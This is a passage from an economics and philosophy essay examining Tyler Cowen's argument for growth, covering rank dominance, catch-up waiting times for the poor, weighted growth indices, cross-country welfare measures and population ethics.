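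Saposnik proved that incomes in outcome x are at least as high as in outcome y at every position exactly when everyone who accepts two conditions ranks x at least as high as y. The conditions are anonymity, applied here to incomes, and that raising somebody's income never makes an outcome worse. If x is at least as high at every position, we can swap people's incomes in y until people are in the same order from poorest to richest as in x. By anonymity, the swaps make y neither better nor worse, and everyone then has at least as much in x. If x is lower at some position, say the tenth from the bottom, then fewer people in x than in y have at least the income of the tenth person in y. Somebody who ranked outcomes by how many people have at least that income would meet both conditions and prefer y.

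This result is useful to Cowen. If equal incomes bring equal welfare, a utilitarian and someone who cares only about the worst off will agree about any pair of outcomes in which one rank-dominates the other, so nobody has to weigh gains against losses. But the agreement depends on anonymity, which the person who drops from 4 to 3 may see no reason to accept. Saposnik (1988), in *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, defends anonymity by imagining people who do not know which position they will hold. For them, rank dominance implies Pareto dominance, since each expects to do better. This assumption rarely fits people living through a reform, because they usually know which position they hold.

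### Three waiting times

Suppose that, just after two paths divide, someone on the faster path has only a fraction r of the income of the person they are being compared with on the slower one. The ratio between the two incomes then grows by a factor of e^(Δg·t), and it reaches 1 when re^(Δg·t) = 1. The wait is therefore

t = −ln(r)/Δg.

The simplest case is an early sacrifice that everybody shares. If people save more and the faster path starts lower by a fraction s at every position, then r = 1 − s and the faster path catches up after −ln(1−s)/Δg years. With a sacrifice of 10 per cent and a growth gap of one percentage point, every position is ahead of where it would have been on the slower path after about 10.5 years.

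Growth may also change how a society divides its income. Suppose the two paths start with the same average income, but faster growth halves the poorest group's share. That group starts with half of what it would have had on the slower path, so it moves ahead only after ln(2)/Δg years, or 69 years if the growth rates differ by one percentage point. Until then, the faster path does not rank-dominate the slower one, even though its average income is higher, and someone who judges by the worst off will prefer the slower path.

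The most demanding comparison is between the poor on the faster path and the rich on the slower one. If the rich start with k times the income of the poor, the poor on the faster path overtake them after ln(k)/Δg years, where Δg is the difference in growth rates. If k is 10 and the difference is two percentage points, this takes about 115 years. After that, even someone who would have been rich on the slower path but is poor on the faster one is better off, so the comparison no longer depends on assuming anonymity over that range of incomes.

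| What growth must make up | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start 10 per cent lower at every position | 21 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |
| Half of the poorest group's share | 139 years | 69 years | 35 years |
| A tenfold difference between rich and poor | 461 years | 230 years | 115 years |

Callard, in the Cato Unbound exchange about the book, describes Cowen's aim as making "the poor of tomorrow wealthier than the rich of today". That is easier to achieve because it compares a society with its own past, so it depends on g, not Δg. If everyone's income grows at 2 per cent a year, the poor will reach the present income of people ten times richer after 115 years, and at 3 per cent after 77. Both societies get there, so the extra percentage point only brings the date forward by 38 years.

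All these waiting times assume that the growth gap lasts, and that the poor lose ground once and then keep pace. If their share of income instead keeps shrinking d points a year faster than it would on the slower path, their income grows only Δg − d points faster, and if d is as large as Δg they never catch up. In 2025, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, the real income of the poorest fifth of American households rose by 1.5 per cent, against 2.1 per cent overall. One year proves very little, but if faster growth caused a shortfall of 0.6 points every year, a one-point growth gap would raise the poorest fifth's income growth by only 0.4 points, and they would need 26 years instead of 10.5 to make up a 10 per cent sacrifice.

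### People who are never repaid

A position in the income distribution lasts as long as the society does, but the person who holds it has only the rest of their life to benefit from faster growth. Suppose a reform cuts someone's income by a fraction s, then raises its growth rate by Δg. They will live to see their income catch up with what it would have been without the reform only if s is less than 1 − e^(−Δg·T), where T is the number of years they have left.

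When they catch up, they are still worse off overall because of the years they spent behind. If we measure each year's shortfall or gain in proportional terms, as a logarithm, the shortfall shrinks at a steady pace and then becomes a gain that grows at the same pace. The gains therefore cancel the losses when twice the catch-up time has passed since the start. The table uses a growth gap of one percentage point.

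| Years left to live | Largest loss from which a person catches up | Largest loss that later gains fully repay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 9.5% |
| 40 | 33% | 18% |
| 60 | 45% | 26% |

A 55-year-old weaver whose earnings halve when a factory opens would not catch up until age 124. Income at the weaver's old rank may be ahead within a few years, but someone else now holds that rank.

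Older people are the least likely to live long enough for faster growth to make up for income they give up, and Cowen wants to spend much less on them. He pointed to this proposal in the Cato Unbound exchange after Callard described his conclusions as close to the status quo. If a government cut the income of someone with ten years to live by 10 per cent to pay for schools, and growth rose by one percentage point as a result, that person would die just before their income caught up with what it would have been. Callard replied that Cowen's case rests on the idea, which she rejects, that a new life partly makes up for a lost one, rather than on evidence about growth. She added that people who expect to be looked after in old age might take more risks when young and so contribute more to the economy.

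John Rawls had a similar worry about whole generations. According to Cowen, Rawls feared that heavy saving would impoverish the first generation and make it the worst-off group, so he considered John Stuart Mill's idea of an economy that stops growing.

### Have the poor shared in growth?

Whether the poorest wait 10 years or 69 depends on how growth affects their share of income. Dollar and Kraay (2002) of the World Bank tested this in *Growth Is Good for the Poor*, defining the poor as the bottom fifth of each country. The growth rate of their average income is the growth rate of the country's average income plus the growth rate of their share. If one plots the growth rate of the poor's income against that of average income across many countries, a slope of 1 means that their share does not change systematically with growth, and a slope below 1 means that it tends to fall when growth is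 faster.

In "Growth Is Good for the Poor", Dollar and Kraay compared growth in the income of the poorest fifth with growth in average income across 285 growth episodes of at least five years in 92 countries. They found a slope of 1.19, and in most of their tests they could not rule out a slope of exactly 1. They warn that errors in the data might be hiding a real effect. About a sixth of the original observations had no figure for the poorest fifth's share of income, so they estimated it from an overall index of inequality.

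Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay (2013), in *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor*, repeated the exercise with better household surveys covering 299 episodes in 117 countries. The slope was 1.06 for the poorest fifth and 1.00 for the poorest 40 per cent. Differences in average growth accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in income growth among the poorest fifth, and 77 per cent among the poorest 40 per cent.

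These are strong results about averages, but individual episodes varied a lot. The income share of the poorest 40 per cent had no overall trend, yet its yearly growth rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Over six years, a typical episode length, growing one point faster raises incomes by about 6 per cent, while a share that shrinks by 2.5 per cent a year lowers the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent by about 14 per cent. Some of that variation is probably survey error. Still, the poor in a country growing slightly faster than its neighbour could easily do worse than the neighbour's poor for several years.

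There were regional exceptions too. According to a summary of the work by Dollar and colleagues, the slope for the poorest 40 per cent was only about 0.6 in Asia in the 1990s and 2000s, and 1.2 in Latin America in the 2000s. A slope of 0.6 would lengthen a wait of 10.5 years to almost 18. But in the 2000s the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent still grew much faster in Asia, at 3.7 per cent a year against 2.3 per cent in Latin America, because Asian economies grew much faster overall.

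Critics objected to the conclusion people drew from the original study. Oxfam's *Growth with Equity Is Good for the Poor* (2000), responding to an early draft, said that almost nobody believed growth was bad for the poor, and that the draft ignored how far the distribution of income affects how much growth reduces poverty. Project Syndicate's *Poverty versus Growth* accepts that growth does not systematically raise inequality but calls it "deceptive" to conclude that the poor gain about as much as everyone else. With a slope of 1, everyone's income rises by the same percentage, so someone with ten times the income gains ten times as much money. That matters a great deal for fairness, but not for rank dominance, which requires only that no position in the income distribution falls behind.

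Wu, Atamanov and colleagues (2024), in *The Growth Elasticity of Poverty*, looked instead at the proportion of people living on less than $2.15 a day. In 575 episodes between 1981 and 2021, a 1 per cent rise in households' average consumption or income came with a fall of about 2 per cent in that proportion, for example from 40 per cent to 39.2. Growth in GDP per person reduced poverty less in Sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, mainly because less of it reached households. If only half of a gap in GDP growth reaches households, every waiting time doubles.

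The growth incidence curve gives the growth rate at each position in the income line-up, so it shows more detail than a slope can. If the curve is above zero everywhere, the later income distribution rank-dominates the earlier one. Ravallion and Chen introduced the curve in *Measuring Pro-Poor Growth* and applied it to China in the 1990s, where household income per person rose at every position. It grew by 7 per cent a year on average, 3 per cent for the poorest hundredth and 11 per cent for the richest. *Urbanization, economic development, and income distribution dynamics in India* (2024) reports growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year over most of India's distribution between 2014 and 2019, but a fall of 5 per cent a year for the poorest twentieth, so the later distribution did not rank-dominate the earlier one.

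China's curve compares China with its own past, but Cowen's argument depends on a comparison with what would have happened on a slower path. The poorest Chinese gained from the faster path only if the slower one would have raised their incomes by less than 3 per cent a year. That is plausible if the alternative was stagnation, but less plausible if it was 5 per cent growth shared equally. The studies of slopes have a similar weakness, because they show how the incomes of the poor moved with average incomes, not what a particular policy would have done for them.

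The curve also cannot show who lost. Suppose Ann earns £10,000 and Bob earns £20,000, and ten years later Ann earns £22,000 and Bob £11,000. Each position has gained 10 per cent, but Bob has lost 45 per cent. Bourguignon (2011), in *Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance*, argues that "status quo matters", and draws curves that group people by where they started. Such a curve would show Ann's gain of 120 per cent and Bob's loss of 45 per cent. *Inequality and Mobility in a Minimal Model for Evolving Income Distributions* (2025) found that the problem is general, because when incomes fluctuate at random, the growth rate of a position differs from the underlying growth rate of the people who hold it. Evidence that the incomes of the poorest fifth grew as fast as the average therefore supports rank dominance, but does not show how many people lost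 income as Bob did.

### Would redistribution now cost much growth?

In *How Liberals Can Be Wrong on Growth but Right on Policy* (Cato Unbound, 2019), Joshua Kim accepts nearly everything Cowen says about compounding, but asks which of his preferred policies it rules out. He says he is willing to give up some growth for two of them, more public money for community colleges and a minimum wage of $15 an hour. He asks Cowen to estimate how much a higher minimum wage would reduce growth and then compound the loss.

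Suppose a programme raises the incomes of the poorest fifth by 20 per cent and lowers the growth rate by Δg. By the waiting-time formula, the poorest fifth are better off with the programme for ln(1.2)/Δg years. That is 18 years if growth falls by a full percentage point, 36 years if it falls by half a point, and 182 years if it falls by a tenth of a point. If the programme instead permanently lowers the level of everyone's income by 5 per cent without changing the growth rate, the poorest fifth are 14 per cent better off with it for good.

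The dispute depends on whether redistribution has a growth effect or only a level effect. The economist Arthur Okun, as BNN Bloomberg's *The Left Shouldn’t Shy Away From Being Pro-Growth* recounts, compared redistribution to carrying water from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. The leak is a level effect, because some income is lost on the way. Cowen objects that people who lose benefits as they earn more face very high effective tax rates, and that high taxes at the top may stifle enterprise. Both are good reasons to expect people to work and invest less, which would lower the level of income. A lower growth rate would need a further cause, such as fewer people starting firms that develop new ideas.

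Cowen replied to Kim that wise spending on education also raises growth. That makes one of Kim's examples a poor test, since both men would support the spending. Cowen added that the same should hold for most economic policies, and referred Kim to his blog for details. In Cato Unbound's *Economic Growth?* (2019), Kim still wanted one concrete case in which his moderately liberal views would leave his grandchildren worse off. Cowen answered that the relevant unit is the whole world, where income inequality has fallen for several decades, and that pro-growth policies would do more for the poor. If they sometimes raised inequality too, he was "fine with that". This is a fair answer from someone who counts everybody equally, but Kim had asked about low-paid Americans, and higher incomes in Asia do not compensate them.

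Neither man had good data to draw on. Dollar and colleagues tested whether 17 measures of policy and circumstance, including school enrolment and public spending on education and health, were associated with a rising income share for the poor, after controlling for average growth. They tried all 131,072 combinations of the measures and found almost no reliable associations. They wanted to include tax progressivity and the size of social transfers, which bear most closely on Kim's question, but too few developing countries had figures.

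Another respondent, Eli Dourado, listed specific policies, which Cowen had not done. In Cato Unbound's *What Does Economic Growth Demand* (2019), he proposed denser building in productive cities, far more immigration, more basic research, and an end to steel tariffs and much occupational licensing. The obvious losers are homeowners, steelworkers and licensed professionals, most of whom are not poor. Kim could accept all of these policies and still want a higher minimum wage, so growth and redistribution conflict over fewer policies than the argument between the two men suggests.

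The World Inequality Lab, a research group in France, has called for limits on growth in rich countries, top income tax rates of 90 per cent, and a fund to move wealth to poor countries. Reason's *The War on Economic Growth Is a War on the Poor* (2026) replies that no poor country has reached decent living standards without first getting richer. That is a strong argument for growth in poor countries, but it does not show how much those countries would lose from slower growth in rich ones. The poor in rich countries would certainly lose something. If the limits cut annual growth by one percentage point, they would cancel a 20 per cent rise in the incomes of the poorest fifth in about 18 years.

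## How can the growth rates of different people and countries be combined?

The incomes of people in a society rarely all grow at the same pace. The usual summary, growth in GDP per person, is the growth rate of average income. It is also an average of individual growth rates, weighted by each person's share of total income at the start of the period, so someone with ten times another person's income has ten times the weight.

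Suppose a society consists of two people with incomes of 100 and 10. One reform would raise the richer person's income to 110, and another would raise the poorer person's to 15. The first would increase total income by 9.1 per cent and the second by 4.5 per cent. But the richer person's own income would grow by 10 per cent under the first reform, and the poorer person's by 50 per cent under the second. If both people count equally, their average growth rate is 5 per cent under the first reform and 25 per cent under the second, so the second ranks higher by this measure.

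| Weights on the two growth rates | Incomes become 110 and 10 | Incomes become 100 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Income shares (10/11 and 1/11) | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Equal weights | 5% | 25% |
| Three-quarters on the poorer person | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| All on the poorer person | 0% | 50% |

Helping the richer person produces more growth only if that person's weight is above five-sixths. Every figure in the table is arithmetically correct, so saying which reform is better for growth requires deciding how much weight to give each person's growth.

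### Choosing the weights

Grün and Klasen (2003), in *Growth, Inequality, and Well-Being*, set out three assumptions, one of which must hold if average income is to measure welfare. The first is that an extra pound adds the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. The second is that everyone has the average income. The third, which Samuelson made, is that society has already distributed income so well that an extra pound does equal good whoever receives it. Few people would accept any of these for a society with incomes of 100 and 10.

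In 1974 Chenery, Ahluwalia and colleagues, in *Redistribution with growth*, a study of developing countries for the World Bank, argued that a lack of capital and access kept the poor from sharing fairly in growth. Montek Ahluwalia and Hollis Chenery proposed an index of growth that makes the weights explicit. They divided the population into income groups, such as fifths, and wrote

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + w₄g₄ + w₅g₅,

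where g₁ is the growth rate of the poorest fifth's income, g₅ is that of the richest fifth, and the weights add up to 1. If each weight is the group's share of income, G is ordinary growth in average income. Equal weights of one-fifth count every group alike, and poverty weights give the poorer groups more than one-fifth each.

Poverty weights are difficult to choose because the index doesn't determine how large they should be. Basu and Subramanian (2019) go to one extreme and use the average income of the poorest fifth, which puts no weight on anyone else. They concede that choosing a cut-off of 20 per cent instead of 30 or 40 is partly arbitrary. Amartya Sen's alternative multiplies average income by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income. According to World Bank slides, this amounts to giving each person's income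 a weight that depends on their rank. With two people, a pound for the poorer one counts three times as much as a pound for the richer one. Sen's index starts at 32.5 in the example and rises by 7.7 per cent if the richer person gains, or 11.5 per cent if the poorer person does. When Grün and Klasen applied several indices of this kind to countries between 1960 and 1998, the ranking of countries changed significantly.

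### Why average the logarithms?

Averaging percentage changes can mislead when incomes change a lot. If two people with incomes of 100 and 10 swap incomes, the richer one loses 90 per cent and the poorer one gains 900 per cent. The equal-weight average is growth of 405 per cent, although the society has the same two incomes as before.

Logarithms remove the fault. Define a person's growth rate over a period of T years as

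gᵢ = [ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0)]/T,

where xᵢ is the person's income. The swap then gives −2.3 for one person and +2.3 for the other, before dividing by T, and the average is zero. The average of these rates is also the growth rate of the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their incomes. In the example it starts at 31.6 and rises by 4.9 per cent if the richer person gains, or 22.5 per cent if the poorer person does. When two outcomes have the same starting point, the starting incomes cancel, so ranking them by average log growth is the same as ranking them by the geometric mean.

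Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020), in *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy*, want governments to publish the geometric mean of incomes, which they call "democratic domestic product", alongside GDP. They describe its growth rate as "one person, one vote" and GDP growth as "one dollar, one vote", and credit Chenery's group with first drawing the distinction. In the United States, average income rose by 13 per cent and the geometric mean by 16 per cent between 1966 and 1980. Between 1980 and 2014, average income rose by 40 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year, while the geometric mean rose by only 20 per cent, or about half of 1 per cent a year. In France the two measures stayed close together.

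These calculations need detailed data on income distribution. Adamou and colleagues used the average income of each hundredth of the population from the World Inequality Database. Distributional accounts like these divide national income among groups, so readers can see each group's growth and apply whatever weights seem right. They can do the same for American households with figures from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

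The growth of the geometric mean depends only on the list of incomes at the start and the list at the end, so it can be calculated without following individuals over time. Like a growth incidence curve, however, it does not show who lost. Ann and Bob changed places in the income ranking, and the growth of their geometric mean is 10 per cent, the same as if each had gained 10 per cent. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low incomes, and a single income of zero makes it zero. Adamou and colleagues therefore left out the bottom tenth of incomes, and their estimates change rapidly with the cut-off until it reaches about that point. This omission is awkward because the measure is supposed to count everyone equally.

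They also make a bolder claim, that the growth of the geometric mean is the rate each individual can expect in the long run. Suppose each person's income either rises by 30 per cent or falls by 20 per cent every year, with equal probability. Average income grows by 5 per cent a year. But someone who has one good year and one bad year ends up with 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times their original income, which is growth of about 2 per cent a year. Over a long enough period, nearly everyone's income grows at about 2 per cent a year, while a small and shrinking group with exceptional luck pulls up the average. In the continuous version of the model, average income grows at a rate μ and the typical income at μ − σ²/2, where σ measures how much individual incomes fluctuate.

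The claim holds in a model where people's fortunes are independent and no money passes between them. Real societies have taxes, pensions and families that share income, and Adamou and colleagues accept that the model may not suit France. Even if the model were right, few people would live long enough for their luck to even out. The equal-weight growth rate usefully describes what happened to a population whether or not the model is true.

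The two rates can stay apart only while inequality keeps changing. The difference between them is the annual change in the mean logarithmic deviation, a measure of inequality equal to the logarithm of average income minus the average of the logarithms. By 2014 the American geometric mean was about 14 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with average income since 1980. If inequality had then stopped widening, the two rates would have become equal, and the 14 per cent gap would have remained without growing. To keep the rates half a point apart for 500 years, the ratio of average income to the geometric mean would have to grow twelvefold. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the growth gap over a few decades, but it matters less for Cowen's comparisons over many centuries, unless growth makes societies ever more unequal.

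### Welfare without a common unit

Incomes have a common unit, but there is no agreed unit for welfare. Suppose the numbers in the two-person example stand for welfare, and somebody measures the poorer person's welfare in units one-tenth the size. In the original units, the totals after the two reforms are 120 and 115, so helping the richer person gives the higher total. With the smaller units for the poorer person, the totals are 210 and 250, so helping the poorer person does. The products change from 1,100 and 1,500 to 11,000 and 15,000, but their order stays the same. A ranking by products, or by the geometric mean, does not depend on the unit used for each person.

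When everyone's welfare is above zero, ranking outcomes by the product of people's welfare is the only ranking that treats people alike, satisfies the Pareto principle and does not depend on the units used for each person. For example, the outcomes (80, 5) and (20, 20) both have a product of 400. Dividing the first person's numbers by 40 and the second person's by 10 only changes the units, and it turns the outcomes into (2, ½) and (½, 2). These differ only by a swap, so by anonymity they are equally good. The same argument applies to any two outcomes with equal products, and the Pareto principle then implies that outcomes with larger products are better.

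Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved a more general theorem that does not assume anonymity. They looked for social welfare orderings that stay the same when the units for measuring anyone's welfare change, and that are continuous, meaning that tiny changes in welfare never make the ranking jump. Which orderings qualify depends on which levels of welfare are possible, and on whether one assumes weak Pareto, which applies only when everyone gains, or the full Pareto principle.

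| Possible levels of welfare | With weak Pareto | With the full Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Weighted product; some weights may be zero | Weighted product; every weight above zero |
| Zero or above | Weighted product; some weights may be zero | Impossible |
| Any level, including below zero | Dictatorship | Impossible |

A weighted product, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, raises each person's welfare to a power and multiplies the results, as in u₁^a₁ × u₂^a₂ for two people. The powers are the weights. They can differ between people unless anonymity is required, which makes them equal and gives the geometric mean. Ranking by products can conflict with the full Pareto principle when someone's welfare is zero. For example, (0, 5) and (0, 6) both multiply to zero and so rank as equally good, but under the full Pareto principle, (0, 6) is better.

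Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a shorter proof of the result about dictatorship. Nebel compares (0, 0) with an outcome in which one person is above zero and the other below, such as (1, −1). A change of units can turn (1, −1) into (1,000, −0.001) or (0.001, −1,000), so all three must rank the same way against (0, 0). Either even a tiny gain to the first person outweighs any loss to the second, or even a tiny loss to the second outweighs any gain to the first. Nebel uses continuity and weak Pareto to show that the same person's gain or loss must decide the ranking when the signs are reversed, and then that this person decides every comparison.

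The theorem suits income fairly well, since most incomes are above zero. It applies to welfare only if no life has welfare below zero, which many people would deny. Nebel also notes that philosophers, including himself, have questioned whether a ranking must ignore changes of unit just because nobody can compare the units. A physics formula may contain a constant whose value changes when one switches from metres to feet, and a rule for adding up welfare might be adjusted similarly.

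Even where the theorem applies, using the geometric mean involves a strong judgement about distribution. Applied to incomes, it implies that doubling a billionaire's income exactly makes up for halving a farm labourer's. Someone who gives priority to the poor will think the labourer's loss far outweighs the billionaire's gain, and will want to give low incomes more than equal weight.

### Gains in more than one good

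People consume many things and have different tastes, so economists often follow Robert Lucas in converting a policy's effect on a person into a single percentage. This percentage, λ, is how much more of everything the person would have to consume without the policy to be as well off as with it. If λ = 0.1, the policy is as good for that person as 10 per cent more of everything.

Eden (2020), in *Aggregating Welfare Gains*, asked how a government could decide whether to approve a change using only these percentages and people's circumstances before and after it. She required the Pareto principle and a weak form of anonymity, under which swapping the goods of two people with the same tastes makes no difference. If tastes are homothetic, meaning that someone who prefers one bundle to another still prefers it when both bundles double, exactly one rule meets both conditions. Under this rule,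 the government approves a change when the product of everyone's (1 + λ) is greater than 1. Suppose two people gain 10 per cent each and a third loses 20 per cent. The percentages average zero, but 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.8 is 0.968, so the government rejects the change. If people may have any continuous tastes in which more is better, no rule meets both conditions.

Eden also found that the result can depend on which good is used to measure gains and losses. Suppose Ann and Bob both value consumption and leisure by their logarithms. Bob gives the two equal weight, while Ann gives leisure twice the weight of consumption. A policy gives Ann 10 per cent more leisure and cuts Bob's consumption by 15 per cent. Ann's extra leisure is worth as much to her as 21 per cent more consumption, and since 1.21 × 0.85 is above 1, the policy passes the rule. Measured in leisure, Ann gains 10 per cent and Bob's loss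 is equivalent to 15 per cent less leisure. The policy then fails, because 1.1 × 0.85 is below 1. An economist who reports gains in consumption therefore gives more weight to people who care a lot about leisure, perhaps without intending to.

### Comparing countries by more than income

Countries differ in how long people live and how much they work, as well as in income. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine these differences by imagining a person who must live a whole life as a random member of a country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or die young. They calculate what fraction of American consumption would make a life in the United States as good to this person as a life in the other country. This fraction, called a consumption equivalent, is their measure of welfare.

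In the simplest version, without discounting or growth, expected lifetime utility is

U = e(ū + ln c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2).

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, and σ² is the variance of the logarithm of consumption, which measures inequality. The constant ū sets how much a year of life is worth apart from consumption, leisure and inequality. If the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed, ln c − σ²/2 is the logarithm of the geometric mean of consumption, so this measure weights people within a country exactly as democratic domestic product does.

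Jones and Klenow applied a fuller version to household surveys from 13 countries. France had 67 per cent of American income per person but 92 per cent of American welfare.

| France compared with the United States | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| Income per person | 0.67 |
| Smaller share of income consumed | 0.86 |
| Life expectancy of 80.1 years against 77.4 | 1.17 |
| 535 hours of work per person a year against 877 | 1.09 |
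| Less inequality in consumption | 1.11 |
| Less inequality in hours worked | 1.13 |
| Welfare | 0.92 |

Welfare and income have a correlation of 0.98 across the 13 countries, which supports Cowen's use of very large income gaps. Smaller gaps are a less reliable guide to welfare, because the typical country's welfare relative to the United States differs from its relative income by about 35 per cent. In wider data for 2007, Singapore had 117 per cent of American income but only 57 per cent of American welfare, because its people worked long hours and consumed less than half of what they produced.

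Welfare and income can also grow at different rates. In the seven countries with surveys from both the 1980s or early 1990s and the mid-2000s, apart from fast-changing Russia and Brazil, welfare grew by 3.1 per cent a year and income by 2.1 per cent. Longer lives account for most of the difference. For some pairs of countries, income grew faster in one and welfare grew faster in the other.

| Yearly growth, 1980–2007 | Income per person | Welfare |
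|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| France | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Japan | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| China | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Botswana | 6.3% | 2.9% |

Botswana's income was catching up rapidly with America's, growing about four percentage points a year faster, but its welfare grew slightly more slowly than America's. AIDS cut its life expectancy from 60.5 to 52.1 years, and the share of income its people consumed fell from 82 per cent to 48 per cent.

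Compounded over a century, the extra percentage point would matter a great deal, as Jones and Klenow point out. But extra growth that comes from longer lives lasts only while life expectancy keeps rising. France's came from three more years of life expectancy over about two decades. If that rise stopped, France would keep the higher level of welfare but lose the extra growth.

The figures also depend heavily on the value of a year of life. Jones and Klenow chose ū so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. A value of $7 million would increase the typical difference between welfare and income from 35 to almost 40 per cent. The figures for very poor countries are the most sensitive. In the model, American welfare is 106 times Malawi's if the years that Malawians lose to early death are valued at the worth of a year of life in Malawi, and 796 times if they are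 valued at the worth of a year in America. The measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, crime and political freedom, and it applies one set of tastes to everybody. It also counts investment against a country until the investment pays off, so it may understate the prospects of a country such as China.

### Counting countries or counting people

Averaging growth across countries requires another choice of weights. In Jones and Klenow's data for 128 countries between 1980 and 2007, income per person grew by an average of 1.75 per cent a year with countries weighted equally and 3.05 per cent with countries weighted by population. The population-weighted average is higher because China and India were both large and fast-growing. The corresponding averages for welfare growth were 2.4 and 3.35 per cent.

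Counting each country once makes sense for studying which policies work, because each country is one trial, whatever its size. But as a way to judge how well people are doing, it gives a resident of Botswana several hundred times the weight of a resident of China, which is hard to defend. Weighting by population avoids this, but it still treats everyone in a country as if they had experienced the national growth rate. Both methods use per-person growth rates, so they don't count population growth itself, which some theories of welfare would consider a gain.

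Average income can also grow because people move between places. Suppose a rich region has an income of 40 per person and a poor one has 20, with 50 people in each. Ten people leave the poor region and earn 40 in the rich one. Average income across both regions rises from 30 to 32 (6.7 per cent), although income per person has not changed in either region. *Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change* (2025) separates this effect of shifting populations from growth within each place, and finds that income-weighted averages of local growth closely match the growth of the whole area. In the example, any weighted average of the two regional growth rates is zero, although the ten people who moved have doubled their incomes.

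## What changes when the societies compared have different people in them?

A growth policy changes who is born as well as how well people live. If a tax reform leads someone to take a job in another city, they may marry somebody else and have different children. Even a couple who would have married anyway may conceive a month later, from a different egg and sperm, and so have a different child. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point in 1983 by comparing two energy policies. One, which he called the Risky Policy, gives people a slightly higher standard of living for two centuries. People would lead different lives and marry different partners under each policy, so who is alive two centuries later depends on which one society chose.

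A reform that changes only a few conceptions in each generation can soon change who most people are. Suppose it changes one conception in ten in each generation, and a child can exist with or without the reform only if both parents do. If the parents' chances are independent, 90 per cent of the first generation would have existed either way, then 73, 48, 21 and 4 per cent of the next four, and about one person in a thousand in the sixth. The fourth generation is born roughly a century after the reform, and a growth gap of one percentage point takes about that long to make one path three times as rich as the other. By the time Cowen's comparison becomes easy, about four-fifths of the people on the richer path would never have existed on the poorer one.

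### Better off than whom?

In Parfit's best-known case, Depletion, a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them, so people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The people who live afterwards would never have existed if the community had conserved, and their lives are still worth living, so depletion did not make any of them worse off. Yet depletion still seems wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, this clashes with the intuition that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone. Philosophers call this clash the non-identity problem.

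Slow growth, like depleting resources, affects which people are later born. Someone born in 2300 after slow growth cannot complain that faster growth would have made them richer, because different people would then have been born. For the same reason, fast growth does not make the rich people of 2300 better off than they would otherwise have been. "Growth makes our descendants better off" is true only if "our descendants" means whoever our descendants turn out to be, just as "the next prime minister" can mean whoever gets the job.

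The change in who exists is awkward for Cowen because the people who lose early exist either way. The weaver whose trade disappears is worse off because of the reform, but hardly anyone alive two centuries later would have been worse off without it, since different people would have been born. If only harm to particular people counted, the weaver's objection would defeat almost any gain to the distant future. The same rule would permit a community to ruin the planet for everyone born after 2300. Few people can accept that, and Parfit did not. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes a passage in which he wrote that he did not want people to become "less concerned about the more remote effects of our social policies", and was tempted to suppress the argument.

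The usual answer is to judge outcomes by how well off people are, regardless of who they are. Rank dominance already does this within one population, and anyone who accepts anonymity there has little reason to reject it for people not yet born. But rank dominance matches positions one to one, so it requires the same number of people on each path.

### When the numbers differ

Suppose two societies each start with 10 million people, and each person consumes four times as much as it takes to make a life barely worth living. In the first, population and consumption per person both grow by 1 per cent a year. In the second, population stays constant and consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year, so total consumption is the same in both every year. Suppose also that a person's welfare is the logarithm of their consumption, measured in multiples of the barely worthwhile level.

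If n people each have welfare u, their society's value is nu on the total view and u on the average view. On critical-level views it is n(u − k), where k is the welfare a life must exceed for its addition to improve the outcome.

| After 100 years | Larger society | Smaller society |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 27.2 million | 10 million |
| Consumption per person | 10.9 | 29.6 |
| Average view | 2.39 | 3.39 |
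| Total view | 64.9 million | 33.9 million |
| Critical level of 1 | 37.7 million | 23.9 million |
| Critical level of 2 | 10.5 million | 13.9 million |

The instruction to maximise growth is ambiguous here, because the two societies rank equally if it refers to the whole economy, but the smaller one ranks higher if it refers to income per person.

The total and average views disagree more as time passes. Population grows exponentially, while each doubling of consumption adds only a fixed amount to its logarithm, so on the total view the larger society's score is 1.9 times the smaller one's after 100 years and 83 times after 500. Even with a critical level of 2, the larger society moves ahead after about 115 years. On the average view it never moves ahead. No population can grow by 1 per cent a year for ever. The two totals would also be almost equal if each extra pound added the same amount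 of welfare. But if each extra pound adds less welfare as people get richer, compounding favours population growth over income growth.

Each view has well-known faults. Suppose 100 people have welfare of 10. Adding one person in torment, with welfare of −10, lowers the average to 9.8, while adding 100 people with welfare of 5 lowers it to 7.5, so the average view ranks adding the tormented person as better. A critical-level view can count good lives as a loss. With a critical level of 2, both societies in the earlier example start with negative scores, although everyone's life is worth living. The total view leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

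### Cowen and the Repugnant Conclusion

Ten billion people with excellent lives, each with welfare of 100, have a total welfare of one trillion. On the total view, a population of more than 100 trillion people, each with welfare of 0.01, is better because its total is higher, even though these people live on what Parfit called "muzak and potatoes". However good the first population is, some larger population with lives barely worth living is better on this view.

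Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, treated this as a symptom of a wider problem, and proved that no ranking can meet four conditions:

- It can rank every pair of outcomes.
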